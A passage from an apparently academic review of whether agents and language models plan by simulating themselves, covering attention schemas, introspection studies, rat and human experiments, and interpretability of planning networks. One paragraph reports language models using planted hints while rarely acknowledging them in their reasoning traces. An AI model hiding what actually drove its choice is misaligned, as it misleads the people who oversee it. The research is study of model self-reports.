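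In another experiment, pairs of networks coloured a picture together. They shared a reward for covering new pixels and lost most of it if both chose the same ones. Pairs in which both networks had a schema averaged 2.04 points, mixed pairs 1.91, and pairs without schemas 1.76. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour more pixels while its partner coloured few. Farrell and colleagues take this as a sign that the partner with the schema had become easier to predict.

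They connect this to work by Premakumar and colleagues, who found in 2024 that networks trained to predict their own internal activity became simpler and more regular. If learning to predict itself also made a planner's later choices more regular, the planner could simulate them more accurately, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Attention schemas in language models

*Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* (Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to look for models of attention in the most capable AI systems. Researchers would first search a system's internal activity for a variable that seems to represent its attention. They would then alter that variable and check whether what the system prioritises and what it reports about itself both change as expected. Normandale and colleagues have not run this test, but they describe it as a workable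 test for consciousness that does not depend on trusting self-reports.

As described, the test might not distinguish attention from a model of attention, because altering attention would change what the system prioritises and probably also what it reports. A better test would alter the suspected schema while leaving attention unchanged at that moment. If the variable is a schema, the report should become wrong immediately, and control should go wrong afterwards, as it did when the ball-catching agents lost their second grid.

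Normandale and colleagues also write that attention schemas have consistently improved cooperation between artificial agents. Two of the four studies they cite for this are the ball-catching experiments, which involve only one agent.

Language models have shown a more limited ability to recover from distraction. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, to explain everyday and technical topics while they added a pattern to its internal activity that pushed it towards an unrelated subject. In 3.8% of its responses, the model broke off, started again and gave a better answer. Four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without the added pattern, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials.

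Much of this self-correction needs no access to internal attention, because the model can notice the problem from the text it has already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the undisturbed model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the disturbed model. But recent text explained only about half of how well the disturbed model stayed on topic after a correction, so something else inside the model probably helps it resist the disturbance. Switching off 26 internal features that they had linked to being on or off topic reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of responses. They do not claim that these features form a model of attention.

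### Directing one's own thoughts

Someone who plans has to direct attention to memories and imagined events as well as things in view. In *The Problem of Mental Action*, Metzinger (2017) asks how a brain can do this when there is no limb to move and no new sensation to predict. Active inference explains raising an arm by the sensations the brain predicts, so it doesn't easily extend to doing a sum in one's head. He proposes that the brain controls how its own networks influence one another, guided by a prediction of what it will know as a result.

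Metzinger distinguishes mental actions from mental behaviour. Adding 2 and 3 on purpose is a mental action, because the person has a conscious goal and can stop. Mind wandering is usually mental behaviour. It may be useful, but while it lasts the person can't decide to end it, often because they haven't noticed it. He considers this ability to stop the core of mental autonomy.

To represent itself as acting in this way, a system needs a model of the thing in control, a model of the goal, and a changing relation between them. Metzinger proposes that people sometimes form an "epistemic agent model", in which they see themselves as trying to find something out.

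Suppose the delivery robot starts a rollout to find out whether it can get through the door, but the simulation drifts towards the spare charger. An attention schema could register that processing has shifted to the charger. A model of the robot as the controller of its thinking would also represent that the robot was trying to learn about the door, and that it can stop the rollout and return to that question. Metzinger cites brain-imaging studies of how people stop themselves from acting, but these don't show that planning depends on such a model. His definition also requires a conscious goal, so the robot's version would at most have the same function.

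Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and theories of the brain, explains awareness without assuming that it exists to control anything. In his account, the cortex learns to predict whatever it can, including its own activity. One regularity it can learn is that it processes thoughts one at a time. The resulting model represents thoughts as entering and leaving a kind of space, which people call awareness. "The apple is in my awareness" describes, in simplified form, the fact that the concept of the apple is active in the cortex, just as "the apple is in the cupboard" describes a fact about the kitchen.

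This explains why a woman can be aware of a stranger at the door without being aware of her brother, even if the stranger is her brother. The two are different concepts in her brain, and only one is active. Location works differently, since whenever the stranger is in the hall, her brother is too. A learned model of this kind can also be only partly right. Someone who pictures awareness as a spirit floating in the room may be right about which thoughts come and go, but nothing corresponds to the spirit or its location.

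Critics can object that Byrnes doesn't explain how brain activity can be about an apple at all. He answers that learning algorithms demonstrably build models that match their surroundings, and he doubts that a deeper theory of "aboutness" exists.

According to attention schema theory, a model of attention should appear where it improves control, whereas on Byrnes's account it should appear wherever an agent's own processing is regular enough to predict, even if the model is of no use. At the highest noise level in the experiment by Piefke and colleagues, the square still carried information about the window, although moving the square at random barely affected the agent's play. This result supports Byrnes's account, but only weakly, because the agent was learning from rewards and not from prediction errors.

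### From a display to a simulated future

The ball-catching agents learn which move to make in each situation and never run a rollout. Their schemas represent the current position of a window on a display, whereas a planner would have to predict its attention several steps ahead, in a situation that may never arise. Research on construals studies which objects people attend to while planning, not whether they model that attention. SubjectZero can follow its own paddle through a rollout but has no model of where its attention will go.

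The benefit may carry over to planning, since Grush's emulator helps control a real movement and can also run with the body disconnected, and an attention schema might do the same. But in the ball game, the second grid gives the agent fresh information about the window at every step. In a rollout, the planner has to continue from its own predictions, so errors about its attention can build up like any others. The planner also has to foresee whatever might draw its attention away, such as the passer-by at the door.

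An extended version of the ball game could test this. Before each game, the agent would choose between two courts. A catch in the first is worth more points, but flashes there sometimes pull the attention window off the ball. The second has no flashes. The agent would choose by running rollouts in a learned world model while the display is blank. Some agents would have a schema that predicts the window's position at every simulated step. Others, with equally large networks and the same number of rollouts, would have a schema only during play.

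The decisive step would be to tamper with the schema only during rollouts, so that it wrongly predicts that the flashes will capture attention. An agent that plans with its schema should then switch to the second court but track the ball as well as before. Tampering with the schema only during play should instead leave the choice of court unchanged and make the tracking worse.

The agent might also avoid the first court because it has scored badly there. To rule this out, the experimenters could make the flashes weaker and let the agent discover the change in a separate exercise, with no courts and no points. An agent that simulates its own attention should then switch to the first court in the next game, while one that had only learned which court gives higher scores would need to play in the first court again before changing its choice.

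## Testing whether an agent plans by simulating itself

A delivery robot may avoid a narrow door because it ran rollouts in which it often jammed there, or because it has a habit of turning left. Its ordinary behavior would look the same in either case. An observer can try to distinguish the two explanations with four tests, ordered from weakest to strongest evidence.

1. Ask for the plan. The robot reports what it is going to do and what it expects to happen.
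2. Change the situation. Engineers change the value of an outcome or one of the robot's abilities, inform the robot, and record its first choice afterwards.
3. Read the prediction. They look inside the robot for the states it expects to reach, before it reaches them.
4. Alter the prediction. They overwrite those states, for instance so that the virtual robot jams, and check whether the real robot takes the other route.

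These tests detect planning more easily than they detect self-simulation. A plan can describe where boxes should go without including the agent that will push them, so a test of self-simulation has to target the self-model.

### Self-reports and self-prediction

A system can describe a plan without drawing on the process that produced its choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in language models' prompts. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. SR²AM's written plans may likewise justify choices it has already made.

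A stricter test compares a system's predictions about itself with those of an equally informed outsider. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues asked language models how they would behave in hypothetical situations, such as whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained one model, and then a second, on records of the first model's behaviour. If both relied only on the records, neither should have had a consistent advantage in predicting that behaviour. But each model predicted itself better than the outsiders did. The researchers also reversed the roles within pairs, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. The method worked on simple tasks but failed on more complex ones.

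Critics replied that a model predicts another model better the more alike they are, and that a model is most like itself. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), these critics found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what this similarity would explain. The paper concludes that models predict themselves better than others, but that these results don't show that models are aware of their own processing.

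More recent evidence is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much a model's explanations of its behaviour helped other models predict that behaviour. They helped more than explanations from outside models, even stronger ones. But the outside models came from different families, so the similarity objection still applies. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) used a simpler comparison, a linear probe that reads only the numerical encoding of the input. The probe matched the model's own performance on the tests the paper examined, so those tests don't show that the model has access to anything it computes after that encoding.

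One apparent success also failed a control test. In 2025, Comsa and Shanahan reported that a language model could identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each word. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song and colleagues gave other models the same prompt and the sentence the first model had written. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that these models could also infer the temperature, and that the first model had no advantage. Its answers followed the style of the sentence rather than the actual setting. But this is a poor test of self-prediction in general, because temperature is applied to the network's output scores after the network has computed them.

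For planning, how a model arrives at its prediction matters more than whether it introspects. It could process the hypothetical situation with the same network that would handle the real one, and report the result. That would be a rehearsal, like the one Vaughan and Zuluaga's robot ran on its own controller, and it would be accurate because the model is similar to itself. The critics' objection therefore counts against introspection but not against self-simulation.

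The model could also recall a stored fact about itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* discusses an experiment in which researchers trained models to have random preferences and then asked them to report those preferences. Other models' reports were unrelated to the true values, so the preferences couldn't be guessed from common sense. But the training may have stored a description of the preferences, which the model could recall without simulating any choice.

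### Changing an outcome or an ability

Psychologists have long separated planning from habit in animals by changing how much an animal values an outcome. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson let hungry rats earn food pellets by pressing a lever. They then paired the pellets with illness for some of the rats, with no lever present. In the final test, the lever delivered nothing, so the rats could not learn about its new results. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others.

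A habit strengthened by past rewards would have kept the rats pressing. In Adams's 1982 follow-up, rats with much more practice did keep pressing after the pellets had lost their value. Psychologists call this test outcome devaluation, and it can therefore show when an animal has stopped taking the outcome into account.

Passing the test doesn't require a rollout, because the rat only needs to remember that the lever gives pellets and that it no longer wants them. An agent can do the same over longer distances with a successor representation, a stored table of where its actions usually lead. In simplified form, the value of action $a$ is

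$$V(a)=\sum_o M(a,o)\,r(o),$$

where $M(a,o)$ is the stored probability that the action leads to outcome $o$, and $r(o)$ is what that outcome is worth now.

For the original narrow door, the delivery robot's table gives a 0.6 probability of reaching the dock, worth 7 points, and a 0.4 probability of a jam, worth −10. The door is therefore worth 0.2 points, less than the corridor's 4. Suppose someone waits by the door to help, so that a jam is worth 0. The door's value rises to 0.6 × 7 = 4.2, and the robot switches to the door immediately, without simulating anything.

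If engineers instead repair the steering, so that the chance of a jam falls to 0.1, the table still contains 0.4. The robot keeps to the corridor until it gathers new experience or something recalculates the table. A planner with an explicit self-model can change that one probability and compute that the door is now worth 5.3. Changing the robot's ability is therefore a better test than changing an outcome's value, and it also targets the self-model.

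People show signs of using both methods. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017), Momennejad and colleagues found that people adapted better when rewards changed than when the paths between situations changed. A stored table explains this difference, but a table alone does not explain why people still partly adapted to the changed paths.

Even if the robot responds immediately to a new ability, its response doesn't show when it ran the simulation. It may have run its rollouts when it learned of the repair and stored the results. The observer can shorten the time between the robot learning of the repair and having to choose, or let it learn of the repair only when it has to choose.

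### Pretending not to know

An agent's knowledge is part of its inner state, so an experimenter can also test whether the agent can simulate itself with different knowledge. Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026) tested this in people in *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*. Their experiments measured how well people can model their own decisions, whereas the maze experiments tested which parts of a scene people include when they plan.

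Of the 1,001 English-speaking adults who took part, 500 played Battleship and 501 played Hangman. Battleship players looked for three ships on a 5-by-5 grid, and Hangman players guessed the letters of a hidden word. Each person played five normal games and five in which they could see the solution throughout but had to play as if they couldn't. The researchers offered a bonus for making the guesses and their timing look like those of a normal game.

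| Average | Normal games | Pretend games |
|---|---|---|
| Battleship: clicks per game | 15.94 | 16.11 |
| Hangman: wrong letters per game | 1.94 | 2.80 |
| Battleship: how much faster hits were than misses | 109 ms | 293 ms |
| Battleship: extra time for the guess after a hit | 182 ms | 236 ms |
| Hangman: how much faster hits were than misses | 386 ms | 297 ms |
| Hangman: extra time for the guess after a hit | 986 ms | 667 ms |

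The Battleship figures exclude 20 people who hit the ships without a miss. The others took about as many clicks as in normal play. In Hangman, pretenders made about one more wrong guess than in normal games, but they made more errors on the words that were harder in normal games. Across words, the error counts in pretend and normal games had a rank correlation of 0.97.

The pretenders' guesses also made sense given what they claimed not to know. After hitting both squares of a small ship, players could check whether it was part of the three-square submarine. Normal players did this 52% of the time if they had not yet found the submarine and 4% of the time if they had. Pretenders did it 22% and 4% of the time, even though they already knew the answer in both cases.

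The pretenders' timing followed the uncertainty they would have faced if they hadn't known the solution. The researchers measured this uncertainty by how evenly the probability was spread over the possible guesses at each point. People were slowest when it was moderate, and pretenders showed the same pattern.

Statistical analysis could still find differences between pretenders and normal players. Pretenders chose less rationally, though much better than chance. In Battleship they exaggerated the normal differences in timing. Their games were also more alike, with the number of misses varying less from game to game, and in Hangman they tended to open with the same letter whatever the category or length of the word. A simple classifier that used three summary measures identified pretenders with 72% accuracy in Battleship and 60% in Hangman. Human judges scored 51% in both, no better than guessing.

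Pretenders are unlikely to have relied on recalling earlier games, because the main results held when the researchers analysed only the first set of games each person played. Before that set, pretenders had played one short practice game but no full normal games that they could imitate.

A more serious alternative is that people put the solution out of mind and then played normally. Mazor and colleagues argue that if people had suppressed the solution imperfectly, traces of it should have affected their guesses and made pretend games noisier. Suppression doesn't explain why the games were more uniform or why people exaggerated their timing. A simplified model of one's own decision-making explains both, much as an actor might exaggerate the typical signs of hesitation. The solution also stayed on the screen, and the main findings held without the few people who reported suppressing it. Mazor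 and colleagues accept that they can't fully rule suppression out.

One failure suggests what such a self-model leaves out. When players had to complete the fruit name "_A_A_A", 90% of normal players guessed B or N, the missing letters of "banana". Among pretenders, 78% of those who knew the word was "banana" did so, but only 29% of those who knew it was "papaya" did. The "papaya" group avoided the giveaway letter P but failed to predict that they would have thought of "banana" if they hadn't known the answer. Perhaps people can simulate choosing between possibilities but not how those possibilities occur to them. Alternatively, "papaya" may be hard to suppress and may block the more common word.

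The experiment is good evidence that people can run a model of themselves with altered knowledge. It doesn't show that they do so when choosing their own actions, because the task required them to imitate themselves.

### Hippocampal activity ahead of the rat

Behaviour alone can't show what an animal predicts, so neuroscientists have looked for predictions in the brain. Rats sometimes pause at a fork in a maze and look towards one arm and then the other. Psychologists have called this vicarious trial and error since the 1930s, because the rat seems to try out each arm without entering it.

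In 2007, Johnson and Redish recorded from groups of place cells while rats made such choices. They used the cells' activity to reconstruct the location the hippocampus was representing. When a rat paused, this location moved ahead of it, first down one arm and then the other. In 2009, van der Meer and Redish reported that cells in the ventral striatum that respond to reward also became active at choice points. Together, the activity in these two areas looks like a rollout followed by an evaluation.

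But the sweeps may not be part of choosing. In 2020, Kay and colleagues found that hippocampal activity could alternate between two possible paths about eight times a second while rats were running, so the alternation doesn't require a pause to deliberate. The activity could also be a memory of a path or a by-product of moving towards a fork. As with replay, activity that represents an option doesn't show that the animal is comparing it with another.

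In 2020, Robinson and colleagues stimulated mice's place cells that normally fire at a rewarded location, and the mice licked as if they were there. This shows that place-cell activity can guide behaviour, but it doesn't test planning. To test planning, an experimenter would have to alter the path a rat imagines at the fork, for example by making the left arm appear to lead to an empty food cup, and see whether the rat turns right.

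Even that result would not show whether the rat uses a model of itself. A sweep represents a series of places and perhaps a reward. To test whether the sweep also reflects the rat's own abilities, the experimenter could make one arm hard for that rat to climb and check whether the predicted outcome changes before the rat tries it.

### Finding and altering plans in a Sokoban player

Researchers can read and overwrite the activity of an artificial network. The most complete tests so far used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

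In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, without a built-in world model or search procedure. By their definition, a planner has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They looked for each of these abilities in turn.

1. Reading the plan. They trained small probes on the network's activity at each square of the 8-by-8 board. One kind predicted whether and from which side the agent would next enter the square, the other whether and in which direction it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than ones that read the board directly, so the network had worked out much of the answer itself.
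2. Watching it form. The decoded paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed when a route turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation, the plans became more accurate.
3. Altering it. They built puzzles with a short and a long route. They added the pattern for "never" at squares on the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one.

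The last step made the agent walk the long way in 90 to 99% of the 200 puzzles designed for this, depending on which of the network's three layers the researchers altered. In another 200 puzzles, it made the agent push a box the long way in 56 to 81%. Random patterns of similar strength did so in 28 to 34% of the walking puzzles and 4 to 32% of the box puzzles.

The researchers may have steered the agent's immediate movement without changing its plan. This is less likely because they stopped adding the direction pattern once the agent had taken that step, and because in their examples the decoded plan also changed elsewhere on the board. However, they kept suppressing the short route throughout. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since it comes mostly from examples of plans changing.

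*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a network with the same design. The researchers sorted the network's 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square, by what they seemed to represent. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high value at a square meant that a box or the agent would move in a certain direction from there. Erasing the information that the path channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing it in a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

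The network's connections extend a path one square at a time, so they encode part of a world model. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that travel back along the path and erase it. If two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, had found strong evidence for a plan but had not found how the network chooses between plans.

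Taufeeque and colleagues also showed how a probe can mislead. They got the agent to take a different action 53.2% of the time by altering the channels for its own movements, but only 20.7% of the time by using directions found by a probe. The probe had also relied on channels that were correlated with the plan but did not drive it.

This network plans, but it doesn't use the planning loop's rollouts, because it also works backwards from the targets. Bush and colleagues found that it still forms plans for boxes when they remove the agent from the board. The network represents the agent's later movements, but much of its plan consists of routes for boxes.

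Disabling one of the agent's movements would test its self-model more directly. Suppose the agent can no longer move left, and a marker on the board indicates this. A network trained with many such changes could learn to avoid plans that require the missing movement. If altering its internal record of the disability also changed the plan, the network would be using that record as part of a self-model. A network whose abilities have never changed gains little from representing them separately.

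### Hidden plans in language models

A language model that plans a sentence predicts its own later output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku could choose a rhyming word before it began a line of verse. When they suppressed the internal features for that word, the model wrote a line that ended with a different word. This is causal evidence of a plan, but the plan may be only a target word, without a simulation of the steps towards it.

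A probe may be able to decode a later word from a model's activity even if the model isn't planning that word. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates information that a probe can find from "causally active planning sites", where replacing the activity with activity from another run changes the output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) counts a model as planning only if an internal feature causes the later word and the model prepares the text for it, as when it writes "an" because "accountant" will follow. In one experiment, probes found features for an animal that the model was going to name, but those features failed the causal test when altered. The paper concludes that the model probably wasn't planning in that case.

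The probe may also do the planning itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reduces this risk by making its probe predict all the steps of a plan at once. If the probe predicted one step at a time and received its earlier predictions as input, it could compute the next step from them, even if the agent had never represented that step.

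### What a capable policy proves

Some evidence for a world model doesn't require probes or alterations. Richens and colleagues proved that a policy that achieves enough goals that take many steps encodes the environment's transition probabilities.

To estimate the delivery robot's chance of jamming, an observer gives it the goal of jamming either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times in $n$ attempts at the door. An optimal robot pursues whichever option is more likely to succeed. As the observer increases $r$, the robot switches to the "at most" option when $r$ reaches the median number of jams. With ten attempts and a 0.4 chance of jamming on each, it switches at $r=4$. The observer can then infer that the chance is between about 0.35 and 0.45, and more attempts narrow this range.

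*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* shows that the robot must encode the probability even if it acts partly at random. But a policy can leave out very rare events, because the permitted error may be larger than their probability.

The theorem supports only a limited conclusion about self-models. The chance of a jam depends on the robot's steering and width, so the recovered model reflects some of the robot's abilities. But it doesn't mark them as belonging to the robot or separate them from the width of the door. The robot's battery charge appears only if it is part of the state. The robot's later choices don't appear at all, because each transition probability is the chance of an outcome given an action, not the chance that the robot will take that action.

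The theorem also assumes that the environment stays the same, but repairing the steering changes it. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) is closer to this case, showing that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. If some of those changes are to the agent's body, the model must include how its body affects its success. But it need not represent the body as the agent's own.

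The cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made a broader claim in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). Their regulator observes the state $S$ of a system and chooses a response $R$ to keep the outcome as constant as possible. They measured this by the outcome's entropy, which is lowest when it is most predictable. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state:

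$$R=h(S).$$

Conant and Ashby called this mapping $h$ a model of the system. Richens and colleagues object that $h$ can assign the same response to every state. A robot that always turns left satisfies the equation, but its policy contains no information about what would happen if it turned right. The theorem therefore shows that the regulator responds to states in a regular way, but not that it has a predictive model.

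Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion because their agent has to succeed at many goals. A robot with one goal can memorise a turn, but a robot that has to jam rarely in some tasks and often in others needs to distinguish the likely results. Neither theorem shows that an agent contains a virtual agent or uses one to choose its actions.

Richens and colleagues also question the use of altered internal states as evidence of a world model. They warn that the argument can be circular, because a researcher who treats a sensible reaction as proof of a world model may already be assuming that the agent adapts competently to the change, which would require a causal world model. The warning applies less to the Sokoban experiments, where researchers measured the agent's reactions and compared them with the effects of random patterns.

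| Test | What a pass shows | What it cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|
| The system describes its plan | It can give an account of what it will do | It made up the account without using it to choose |
| It predicts itself better than an equally informed outsider | It has an advantage that the shared evidence doesn't supply | Stored facts about itself, or greater similarity to itself than to the outsider |
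| Its first choice changes when an outcome loses value | Its choice depends on the outcome's present value | A stored link between action and outcome, with no rollout |
| Its first choice changes when one of its abilities changes | It can use a new fact about itself | A learned rule for such changes, or simulation that took place earlier |
| It behaves as if it lacked some knowledge | It can approximate its own decisions in another state of mind | Suppression of the knowledge, or a self-model that it doesn't use for planning |
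| An observer can read its later states from its internal activity | Information about those states is present | A by-product that doesn't affect the choice, or a prediction made by the probe |
| Altering those states changes its action as predicted | The action depends on the altered activity | Direct steering of the action, or a plan without a virtual agent |
| It succeeds at many different long goals | Its policy encodes how its environment responds to actions | A policy that never runs rollouts and has no separate self-model |
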